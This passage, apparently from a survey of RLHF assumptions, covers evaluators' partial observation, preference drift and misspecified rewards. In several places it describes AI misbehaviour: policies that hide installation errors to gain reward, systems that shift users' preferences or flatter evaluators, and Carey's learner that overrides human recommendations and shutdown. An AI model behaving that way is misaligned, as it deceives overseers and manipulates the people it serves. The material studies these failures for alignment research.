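A policy is "deceptive" here if it raises its score while making the evaluator overestimate it more, whether or not the agent intends anything. The theorem gives no minimum size for the damage, and it concerns the policy with the highest score, which a real training run may not reach. It extends to direct preference optimization.

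### Trust and suspicion

Lang and colleagues test whether a suitably suspicious evaluator would avoid both problems. In their example, an agent installs one software package and can then try to install a second. The first adds 1 to the reward. The second adds 10 if the installation works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace. The evaluator dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

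With a 50% chance of success, the expected return is 3.5 for trying openly, 3 for trying with errors suppressed, and 1 for stopping after the first package. If the log shows only the first package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she scores this log 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, compared with −4 for an open failure. Suppressing errors then has an expected score of 4.5, compared with 3.5 for trying openly, so RLHF selects suppression. If she thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely, she scores the log below −4, and RLHF selects the open attempt.

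Suspicion does not help when the installation is unlikely to work. With a 10% chance of success, the best policy is to stop after the first package. An evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9 scores stopping at −4.4 and an open attempt at −2.5. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, at a true loss of 3.5, because the log shows that the agent is hiding nothing. If the evaluator were less suspicious, RLHF would select the hidden attempt instead. Whenever the chance of success is below a third but not zero, RLHF never selects stopping, however suspicious the evaluator is, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while a hidden attempt produces it only when it fails.

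In another version, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the evaluator would rather not read. The best policy is to install the package without the log. RLHF instead selects a policy that skips the installation if the evaluator trusts that silence means success, and one that installs with the log if the evaluator doesn't. No level of trust leads to the best policy, because skipping the installation looks the same as a success without the log and carries no risk of a visible failure.

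When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with various beliefs and penalties, the agents' behaviour switched where the theory predicted, apart from four cases in the second version. This confirms the calculations but gives no evidence about how people form beliefs. For such evidence, Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models led people with limited time or competence to overrate the models' answers to questions and programming tasks.

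### What remains ambiguous when beliefs are known

An ordinary learner fails partly because it wrongly assumes evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues therefore ask how much a learner could infer if it knew exactly what the evaluator believes after each record.

List the true returns in a vector $G$, with one entry for each course of events, and the beliefs in a table $\mathbf{B}$, with one row for each record. The evaluator's judgements are then $\mathbf{B}G$. Her comparisons reveal only differences between these judgements, so another return function $\tilde G$ fits the same data exactly when $\mathbf{B}\tilde G$ and $\mathbf{B}G$ differ by a constant $c$. Each row of $\mathbf{B}$ contains probabilities that add up to 1, so multiplying a constant by $\mathbf{B}$ leaves it unchanged. This gives

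$$\mathbf{B}(\tilde G - G - c) = 0.$$

The *kernel* of $\mathbf{B}$, written $\ker \mathbf{B}$, is the set of vectors that $\mathbf{B}$ turns into zero. The return function must also come from a reward function. If $\Gamma$ is the operation that adds up rewards into returns, the set of returns it can produce is its *image*, $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$. The return functions that fit the feedback are therefore

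$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

Lang and colleagues call this intersection the *ambiguity*. Unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best even in the environment where the learner collected the data.

The example with two agents has four possible outcomes: a confirmed success, a reported failure, an unrecorded success and an unrecorded failure. In that order, the beliefs after a confirmation, an error message and a clean record are

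$$\mathbf{B} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The kernel consists of all multiples of (0, 0, 1, −9), since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If the returns can take any values, the learner cannot tell the true values (1, 0, 1, 0) from (1, 0, 0, 9), because both give a clean record a score of 0.9. Training a policy on the second set would reward it most for failing without leaving a trace.

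If the learner may assume that successes and failures are each worth the same whether or not anyone records them, then returns must have the form $(a, b, a, b)$. The only vector of this form in the kernel is zero, so the ambiguity disappears and the learner correctly values both agents at 0.5. But the assumption is false for an evaluator who cares about concealment, like the one who thinks a hidden failure is worse than an open one.

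Lang and colleagues' two installation examples also differ in this respect. When the agent can suppress errors, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed any. The feedback therefore determines only an average of the values of these two outcomes, so it is consistent with a very high reward for succeeding with errors suppressed.

The version with quiet installation has no ambiguity. Runs that the evaluator can identify from their logs determine the rewards of the individual steps, and these add up to the value of stopping after the first package. If she scores a silent log 4.5 above that value and believes with probability 0.9 that it came from a success, a success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more than stopping.

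Lang and colleagues tried the repair on a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew:

| Situation | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors can be hidden, 50% chance of success, moderate suspicion | Try openly | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| Errors can be hidden, 10% chance of success, high suspicion | Stop | Tries openly | Stops |
| Success is silent, high trust | Install quietly | Skips the installation | Installs quietly |
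| Success is silent, low trust | Install quietly | Asks for the long log | Installs quietly |

Knowing the beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The failure in the first row was due to the remaining ambiguity. The second row has the same kind of ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck.

They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. If the learner thinks the evaluator's trust is 0.85 instead of 0.9, it values a silent success at 5.3 instead of 5. How small the error must be depends on how much each outcome affects her judgement. If her trust is 0.02 and the learner assumes 0.01, it infers a value of 10 instead of 5.

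### When the learner does not know what she saw

A learner may have a full record of what happened but not of which parts the evaluator noticed. Suppose half the evaluators notice an error in a long log and choose the other log 88% of the time, while the rest miss it and choose each log half the time. Overall, 69% choose the log without the error. A learner that assumes everyone noticed will infer that the error lowers the log's value by 0.8, when it really lowers it by 2. If the learner were told that only half had noticed, it could work out the 88% and infer the correct value.

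Lang and colleagues give general conditions under which a learner can undo this averaging if it knows how likely each observation is. In one case, the feedback is enough even though the learner never knows what the evaluator saw. The evaluator must see a randomly distorted version of events, the distortion must be mild enough that averaging over it can be undone, and she must form her beliefs using Bayes' rule.

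A fixed blind spot is worse than random noise. If two courses of events always leave the same record, the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$ contains nonzero vectors, and only restricting the possible returns can remove the ambiguity.

### Evaluators who do not understand the work

People don't assign a probability to every possible course of events in a complicated task. Lang and Forré therefore describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*, the properties of an outcome that matter to her. She values an outcome by multiplying the strength of each feature by how much she likes that feature, then adding up the results. She bases her feedback on how strong she believes each feature is, and she can be wrong about this even when she sees everything.

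In one example, an evaluator judges blocks of code by whether they work, how simple they are, and whether they contain syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. One block has a vulnerability that she doesn't notice, and she sees no other vulnerable code. Her feedback contains no information about how she feels about vulnerabilities, so a return function that rewards them fits it perfectly.

Adding one block with a vulnerability that she does notice can resolve the ambiguity, even though she still misses the other. Suppose working code is worth 1 to her and a vulnerability −5. She scores the block with the unnoticed vulnerability 1 and the block with the noticed one −4. If the learner's model correctly records which vulnerability she noticed, subtracting the scores recovers the −5. If the model treats both as noticed, the two blocks have the same features but different scores. A learner that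 minimizes squared error will then estimate the value of a vulnerability at −2.5, provided the other blocks fix the value of working code.

Lang and Forré prove the general result that the feedback determines the return function if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes she has seen. She can make many mistakes as long as the learner has an accurate model of them and she judges a varied enough set of examples.

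An evaluator's beliefs are part of the planner, so the learner can't infer them from the feedback alone. If she gives a clean record a score of 0.9, she could value success at 1 and believe it is 90% likely, or value it at 0.9 and be certain of it.

Lang and Forré relax the requirement somewhat. A learner can use a different belief model if that model can reproduce every combination of returns and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The learner can therefore use more features than the evaluator has in mind. But a richer model may leave more ambiguity, so the evaluator has to judge more varied examples.

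They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, since researchers can already translate some of these into concepts that people understand. They haven't tested this. It would require the AI model to represent what the evaluator believes as well as what is true, and a developer would need some other way to check that it does so correctly.

Other researchers try to give the evaluator better information. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback in simulated hindsight, after showing the evaluator what a response might lead to. This helps only if the simulation is accurate about the things she would otherwise misjudge.

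Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model to look for deception in the full record of an agent's work, while a fixed verifier checks the second model's accusations. They prove that honesty is the agent's best response if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalties for deception outweigh the gains. They also report less deception in experiments with small language models. The method still depends on a complete record and a verifier that can judge claims about it.

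### Comparing judgements with and without full information

A developer can test whether evaluators see enough by giving some of them more information. One group judges a sample of the agent's work as usual, and another judges the same work with complete logs and plenty of time. The developer can then use the differences between their scores to estimate the overestimation and underestimation errors. In the example with clean records, checking 100 of them would turn up 50 successes, give or take 5, while the evaluator expects 90.

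The sample has to come from the current policy, because training can change what a record means. Rare problems are also easy to miss. If one in a thousand clean records hides a disaster, a developer would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

Evaluators with more access may still not understand the work. A developer can test this by inserting known flaws, such as security vulnerabilities, and counting how often evaluators notice them. The results also give the learner some of the information about evaluators' beliefs that Lang and Forré's method needs, but only for flaws that someone knows how to insert. A developer can easily record what was on an evaluator's screen, but it is harder to tell which parts she read or understood.

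Like measurements of $\beta$, these checks require someone who knows the right answer, and for a very long proof nobody may know it. An expert with every available log may then make the same mistake as an ordinary evaluator. If neither the full logs nor the summary shows the agent's failures, experts and ordinary evaluators will both score its work 0.9, and their agreement will look like evidence that the evaluators see enough.

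## Stationarity: preferences that do not change

An evaluator who sees and understands everything may still want something different next month. Recovery theorems exclude this by assuming *stationarity*, meaning that one reward function applies throughout. The term covers three assumptions, each used at a different point in the proofs.

Stationarity means that a person's reward function stays the same over time. A proof requires this assumption when it treats the labels she gives in January and June as draws from the same distribution.

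Asking a person for a label must not change her reward. The learner in a proof estimates one number for each response, or one weight for each feature, so every label has to be evidence about the same number or weight, however the developer words the question or orders the responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) points out that developers also rely on this assumption when they collect only one label per pair.

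The proofs assume that the trained system does not change the evaluator's reward. A regret bound measures the final policy against the reward behind the evaluator's labels, which she gave before that policy existed. If the system changes what she wants, the bound applies only to how well it serves her old preferences.

These assumptions can fail separately. A person whose preferences don't drift on their own may still answer differently when someone rewords the question, or want new things after using a chatbot for a year.

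### A preference that reverses

Suppose an evaluator compares responses A and B many times. She chooses A 80% of the time in the first half of the data and 20% of the time in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's in the first half and 1.39 lower in the second. In the pooled data A wins half the time, so the maximum likelihood estimate gives A and B equal rewards, as if she were indifferent, even though she had a clear preference in each half.

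More labels make this estimate more precise but not more accurate. After 10,000 labels its standard error is only 0.02, though it is off by 1.39 in both periods. Testing the model on a random sample of held-back labels would not reveal the error, because those labels also split evenly. A policy that chooses A and B equally often would lose about 0.69 per choice, measured by her current preferences.

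Drift can even make the learner infer the opposite of a preference she held throughout. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and 2 in spring, and 0, 2 and 1 in autumn. If the developer compares A with B in spring and B with C in autumn, the learner infers that A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1. It therefore puts A above C by 2, although she preferred C to A by 1 in both seasons.

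### Do evaluators give the same answer twice?

Few studies have asked people to judge the same chatbot responses twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first rated one response "much better" and 59% when they had rated it "slightly better". The sample is too small to establish that difference.

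A 68% repeat rate does not show that anyone's preferences changed, because a fixed reward with ordinary Bradley–Terry errors could produce it. An evaluator who picks her favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, makes the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This calculation ignores ties, which participants could also declare.

Judgements that have little to do with values vary too. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated the same pairs in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning.

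In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three uncontroversial choices and 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones.

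Haste does not seem to explain the reversals. Participants took longer over their unusual answers. On one of the choices, for example, these took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for their usual ones. Participants were also less consistent when a model of their own priorities rated the two patients as nearly equal. This is consistent with random error, since the Bradley–Terry model predicts more reversals when the options are close.

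Finding drift requires checking whether people contradict themselves more as time passes. If the reward is fixed and errors are independent, people should reverse their answers as often after an hour as after two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through three to five sessions of similar kidney-allocation choices. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated choices 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

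The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). In three of four tests on the least stable participants, a model trained on one session predicted choices less accurately the later they were made. This suggests that some people's priorities drift within two weeks, and the researchers expect larger changes over longer periods.

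Many of the more stable participants relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues note that these people may have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. A developer should give later answers less weight if people were getting tired, and more if they were working out their views. In the example of the reversed preference, giving later labels four times the weight would move the estimate from 0 to −0.75. Whether this improves the estimate depends on why she changed, which a developer cannot tell from her choices alone.

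### Random error and constructed preferences

Psychologists have found that people often have no preference until they are asked, and then construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. For instance, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

Random error and constructed preferences both produce inconsistent answers, but they affect a learner differently. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward between A and B, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function. With random error, the evaluator chooses A with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ regardless of how the question is asked. With a constructed preference, the probability is $\sigma(\Delta_c)$, where $c$ stands for the conditions of the question, such as its wording and what came before it.

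An evaluator might choose A 80% of the time under one wording and 20% under another. If the developer uses both wordings equally often, the learner again infers indifference. When preferences are fixed, more labels average out random error and bring the estimate closer to $\Delta$. For constructed preferences, the estimate instead gets closer to a compromise between the $\Delta_c$ values, and that compromise depends on how often the developer used each wording.

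Some people have no view and answer only to be cooperative, which survey researchers call a *non-attitude*. When they compare two responses, their answers might split evenly, and a learned difference of zero would do little harm, but habits can also skew their answers. Wu recalls an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and took the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Developers can cancel out a habit like this by randomizing the order of the responses, but that doesn't cancel out a habit of picking longer ones.

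Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They examined pairs of very similar items scored by the same person and counted those with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the international dataset of chatbot feedback, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differed by that much. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) did.

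Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often preferences are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues also report an average difference of 23.7 points across all the PRISM pairs. To produce that average if only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, that fifth would have to differ by almost 60 points on average, yet the 44 cases they examined most closely averaged 35. The PluriHarms figure comes from 100 people's ratings of just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, so a large difference could be correct. For the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

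Individual cases are more persuasive. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words. A third gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

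Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 PRISM cases, which all had identical prompts and responses, into 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement errors and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. The classification relies on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. The 57% figure can't be generalized to all feedback because they selected cases that were already inconsistent.

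Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased toward leniency, but leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so removing inconsistent raters may favour people who call everything harmful.

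A defender of the standard model could reply that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a richer noise model could account for the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues accept the first point for many constructed preferences. They object to the second because a noise model does not distinguish an answer that depends on legitimate considerations from one that depends on irrelevant wording.

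Wu tested whether evaluators notice when someone changes their answers. Fifty people chose between chatbot responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

This shows that people can defend a choice they did not make, but not that the original choice was arbitrary, since someone may choose carefully and then miss the substitution. Earlier experiments that Wu cites bear more directly on whether asking alters preferences. Swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Ordinary labelling involves no such deception, so its effect on preferences may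 be much smaller.

Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels. Reversing 30% of the labels harmed the models far more when the reversed pairs were the closest calls than when they were the clearest. If evaluators construct their preferences mainly when the choice is close, the overall error rate will understate the harm.

### Systems that change what people want

Even if people's preferences are stable before training, the trained system may change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by adding a person's *cognitive state* $\theta$ to the usual decision process. It includes everything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs and emotions. The system's action $a$ affects both the next state of the world and her next cognitive state, through the transition function

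$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he dislikes the theories, so showing them has a reward of −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing has a reward of 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, ten showings earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so a system that maximizes total reward will convert him. By his original standard, the same ten showings are worth −1,000.

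A learner that assumes a static reward adds up these judgements as if they came from one reward function rather than from two versions of Bob, so changing Bob becomes another way to increase the total reward. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems do something similar when they maximize clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A general theorem covers a person whose reward can change only once, as a result of a particular action by the system. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it could without it, then every optimal policy causes the change when the system plans far enough ahead. Shorter planning does not solve the problem, because a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, which attracts users now and disappoints them later.

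Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives that a developer might choose instead of ignoring the change:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything before | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterwards |
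| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It can lock in her early views or make her unhappy later |
| Natural-shift reward | Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her improve on those views, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
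| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | It permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one "correct" reward function | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change her |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every reward she could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

They compare standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because evaluators judge a response after reading it. Training therefore rewards a response that flatters or persuades an evaluator into approving of it.

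The failures occur in small invented examples, so they show that each objective can go wrong but not how often it would. But Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows all the reward functions and how they change, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice.

### Which of her preferences should count

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant can infer from each request what she wanted when she made it, but not which request to follow. At each time, Alice would choose the policy that serves the preferences she has then. So if she has a true reward, her behaviour does not show when her preferences reflect it.

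The mathematics does not settle the question either. If we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with piano lessons that he hates at first and later loves, the numbers stay the same, but many people would approve of the influence.

One reply is to use the person's initial preferences, which the system had no part in forming, but something else may have formed them badly. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system infers his reward, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will convert him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that pursues this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one even though he hates it.

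Another reply is to accept only changes that the person approves of. Successful manipulation makes the person approve of the change, so approval afterwards is not enough. Requiring approval beforehand would exclude changes that people can appreciate only afterwards, such as coming to love a kind of music. If every version of the person must approve, the assistant can do nothing for Bob, because his two versions disagree about everything it could do.

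A more ambitious reply is to use the preferences she would have if she knew more and had reflected for longer. This would discount passing moods and manipulation. But nobody can observe these preferences, and she may never reach them. A developer would have to assume what counts as good reflection, much as a developer who infers values from behaviour has to assume a planner. Her conclusions might also depend on which arguments she heard first.

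*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that alignment stop treating preferences as the target. It holds that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request and ask whether it still stands. People would then have to agree on what a good assistant does, which a theorem about recovering a reward function would not settle.

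The argument shows that deciding between a person's preferences takes a value judgement that the data cannot supply, which does not imply that all of the preferences deserve equal respect. Often no such decision is necessary, because one policy is best under all the reward functions the person might have. For example, someone who wants a bug fixed today will probably not wish next year that the assistant had left it in.

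### What a developer can check

A developer can test for drift by repeating questions after different intervals. If people's answers agree 76% of the time when the questions are repeated a day apart and 70% of the time when they are repeated three months apart, random error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, given enough data. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 850 repeats at each interval. Very short intervals make a poor baseline because people may remember their first answers and repeat them, and the drop in agreement as that memory fades would look like drift.

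A developer can measure how the question affects evaluators' choices by randomly assigning them to different wordings and to different orders of the same responses. With 400 evaluators for each wording, the developer would usually detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often they choose response A. The test covers only the wordings the developer tries, and it does not show which of them elicits an evaluator's real preference, if she has one.

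The system's influence on preferences is harder to measure because people also change for other reasons. Suppose the share of users who prefer A rises from 50% to 60% over a year, while the share among similar people who did not use the system rises from 50% to 58%. The system then accounts for only 2 of the 10 points. Without the comparison group, a developer might attribute all 10 points to the system, or none of them.

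Random assignment would make the groups comparable, but people without access may still talk to users or read text that the system wrote. If a chatbot is widely used, there may be few unexposed people left to compare with. A developer cannot run this test on the finished system before anyone has used it, so anyone proving a regret bound before release has to assume the test's result.

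## Realizability and coverage: from identification to convergence

Suppose all the earlier assumptions hold, so that one evaluator with fixed preferences sees everything and follows the Bradley–Terry model. Her exact choice probabilities would then identify her reward up to a constant for each prompt. But a developer has only a finite sample of her choices and a learner that can represent only some reward functions. A proof that this learner converges has to assume *realizability*, meaning that the true reward is among those functions. To show that a policy trained on the learned reward does well, the proof has to assume *coverage* as well, meaning that the comparisons are informative about everything the policy may do.

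### A prior that leaves out the truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each reward function a probability. After every choice, it raises the probability of the functions that predicted the choice well. The updated probabilities are the *posterior*. A function with a prior probability of zero stays at zero no matter what data the learner sees.

When the model is correct, the posterior converges to the true value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when the model is incorrect, under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain several values, and may never settle on any of them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this kind of result to very large models. The posterior concentrates near the hypotheses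 with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which are the wrong hypotheses that predict the data best.

For example, suppose an evaluator's reward for A exceeds her reward for B by 1, so she chooses A 73% of the time. The learner considers only two possibilities, a difference of 0 and a difference of 3. She would choose A 50% of the time under the first and 95% under the second, so the first is closer to her actual behavior. If she chooses A in 73 of 100 comparisons, a learner that started with even odds will give odds of about 15 million to one that she is indifferent.

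The learner may also never settle on an answer. Suppose she is indifferent, but the learner considers only the possibilities that she prefers A by 1 or B by 1. The learner's log odds that she prefers A are then the number of times she has chosen A minus the number of times she has chosen B. After 10,000 comparisons these counts typically differ by dozens, so the learner is almost certain of one preference. As the data grow, the difference keeps changing sign, and the learner keeps switching to near certainty in the opposite preference.

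*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) builds realizability into the problem. In its game, a human and a robot both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines this reward, but both know the prior from which $\theta$ is drawn, so the robot's prior always includes the true $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell et al. prove that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

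"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose the real human values her first two paperclips at 2 each, any further paperclips at nothing, and every staple at 1. She makes two paperclips. If the robot starts with all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely and expects her to make what she values most, it will infer that $\theta$ is above 0.5 and make 90 more paperclips. These are worth nothing to her, whereas 90 staples would have been worth 90. No value of $\theta$ describes her preferences, so the robot cannot converge to a correct belief about them.

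Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much harm such an error can do. A learner chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows $\theta$ and recommends an action. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the learner's formula for the risky action is $2+52\theta$. The risky action then looks better for either value of $\theta$, and the learner takes it whatever the human recommends. In half of these cases the human loses 50. Her average reward over all cases falls from 1.5 to about −1.05.

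Letting the human recommend a shutdown does not help, because the faulty learner computes a higher expected value for continuing. Hard-coding the learner to obey shutdown instructions helps, as long as it cannot avoid situations where the human could give one. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same failure.

Suppose the formula is correct, but the designers gave $\theta = 1$ a prior probability of zero. The learner allows for the human acting at random 1% of the time, so it will attribute every recommendation of the safe action to this randomness. If the prior probability had been one in a million, two independent recommendations would have been enough for the learner to choose the safe action. Each multiplies the odds of $\theta = 1$ by 199, so two bring the odds to about 0.04, and the safe action becomes the better choice once they pass 1/51, or about 0.02.

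A natural remedy is therefore to use a very broad prior, since even a tiny weight on the truth grows quickly. Carey replies that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which may leave out something important. A prior broad enough to include every planner would also bring back the ambiguity between planners and rewards, which a preference for simplicity did not resolve.

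### Linear rewards on known features

RLHF theorists usually formulate realizability as Cho and Sun do, by assuming that the true reward is linear in known features. These features are the numbers in a language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. Liu and colleagues report 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2 model, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) make this assumption for two groups of evaluators. They look for a policy that serves one group as well as possible while guaranteeing the other a minimum average reward. They warn that fitting a linear layer on top of a network does not establish that the true reward is linear in the network's features.

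A good fit can be almost meaningless. With 8,192 features and 5,000 comparisons whose feature differences are linearly independent, some set of weights will fit every label, even if the labels are random.

Even with enough data to prevent this, a linear reward may be unable to represent the evaluators' reward. Suppose that 90% of prompts are casual and 10% ask for a letter of condolence. A joke adds 1 to an evaluator's reward in a casual response and subtracts 3 in a condolence letter. The learner has one feature for whether the response contains a joke and another for the type of prompt. The prompt feature is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of every comparison, and a linear reward has to give jokes the same weight in both types of prompt. If every comparison is between a response with a joke and one without, evaluators will choose the joke 66% of the time, and the learned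 weight will be about 0.68. A policy trained on this reward would put jokes in condolence letters, and more labels would only make the estimate of 0.68 more precise. Latham and Moharrami make the general point that the error from a misspecified reward class need not vanish as the data grow.

The developer could add a feature for jokes in condolence letters, or let the network learn it. Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features are not fixed in advance. This makes realizability more plausible but weakens the convergence proofs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the true reward still minimizes the expected loss when the reward is a nonlinear function of its parameters, but their bound on the estimation error then contains a term that depends on the function's curvature and does not shrink with more data. They leave open how to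 remove this term.

### What a restricted class loses

*Mind the Gap* uses the *minimizability gap* to measure how much loss a restricted class adds. The gap is the lowest average loss that a single function in the class can achieve, minus the average of the lowest losses achievable on each comparison separately. In the joke example, the best single weight has an average loss of 0.639. Separate weights for the two kinds of prompt would lower the average to 0.543, so the gap is 0.096. If the class contains every possible function, the gap is zero.

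The paper also proves a negative result about classes that resemble neural networks. These classes can rank any single pair correctly, but they give the two members of some pairs, such as near-synonyms, almost identical scores. For such a class, no general bound can guarantee that a low training loss means a low rate of ranking errors.

The proof uses a single pair of responses, A and B, whose scores can differ only slightly. Evaluators always choose A. If the scores can differ by at most 0.01, the lowest possible loss is 0.688. A function that scores both responses as zero has a loss of 0.693, which is almost as good, but it gets the order wrong every time under the paper's rule for ties.

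This example also violates realizability. If the true reward were in the class, the reward for A could exceed the reward for B by at most 0.01, and evaluators would choose A at most 50.25% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The theorem therefore describes what may happen when evaluators feel strongly about a distinction that the network barely represents, such as a missing "not" in a long answer.

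The paper's proposed remedy is a minimum difference, or *margin*, between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. A fixed margin would force the model to score responses differently even when they mean the same thing, so the paper scales the margin to the difference in meaning. The measure of that difference must reflect what evaluators care about. If it rates the answers with and without "not" as nearly the same in meaning, the margin between them will be small when it should be large.

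### The comparison covariance

Suppose the true reward really is linear in known features. Write $\theta^*$ for its weights, $\hat\theta$ for the maximum likelihood estimate and $x_i$ for the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma + \lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top.$$

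$\Sigma$ is the *comparison covariance matrix*, which records how much the compared responses differ in each feature and which features vary together. The other terms are these:

- $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the logistic curve can have for the permitted rewards. It is 0.105 if rewards can differ by at most 2, and 0.000045 if they can differ by 10.
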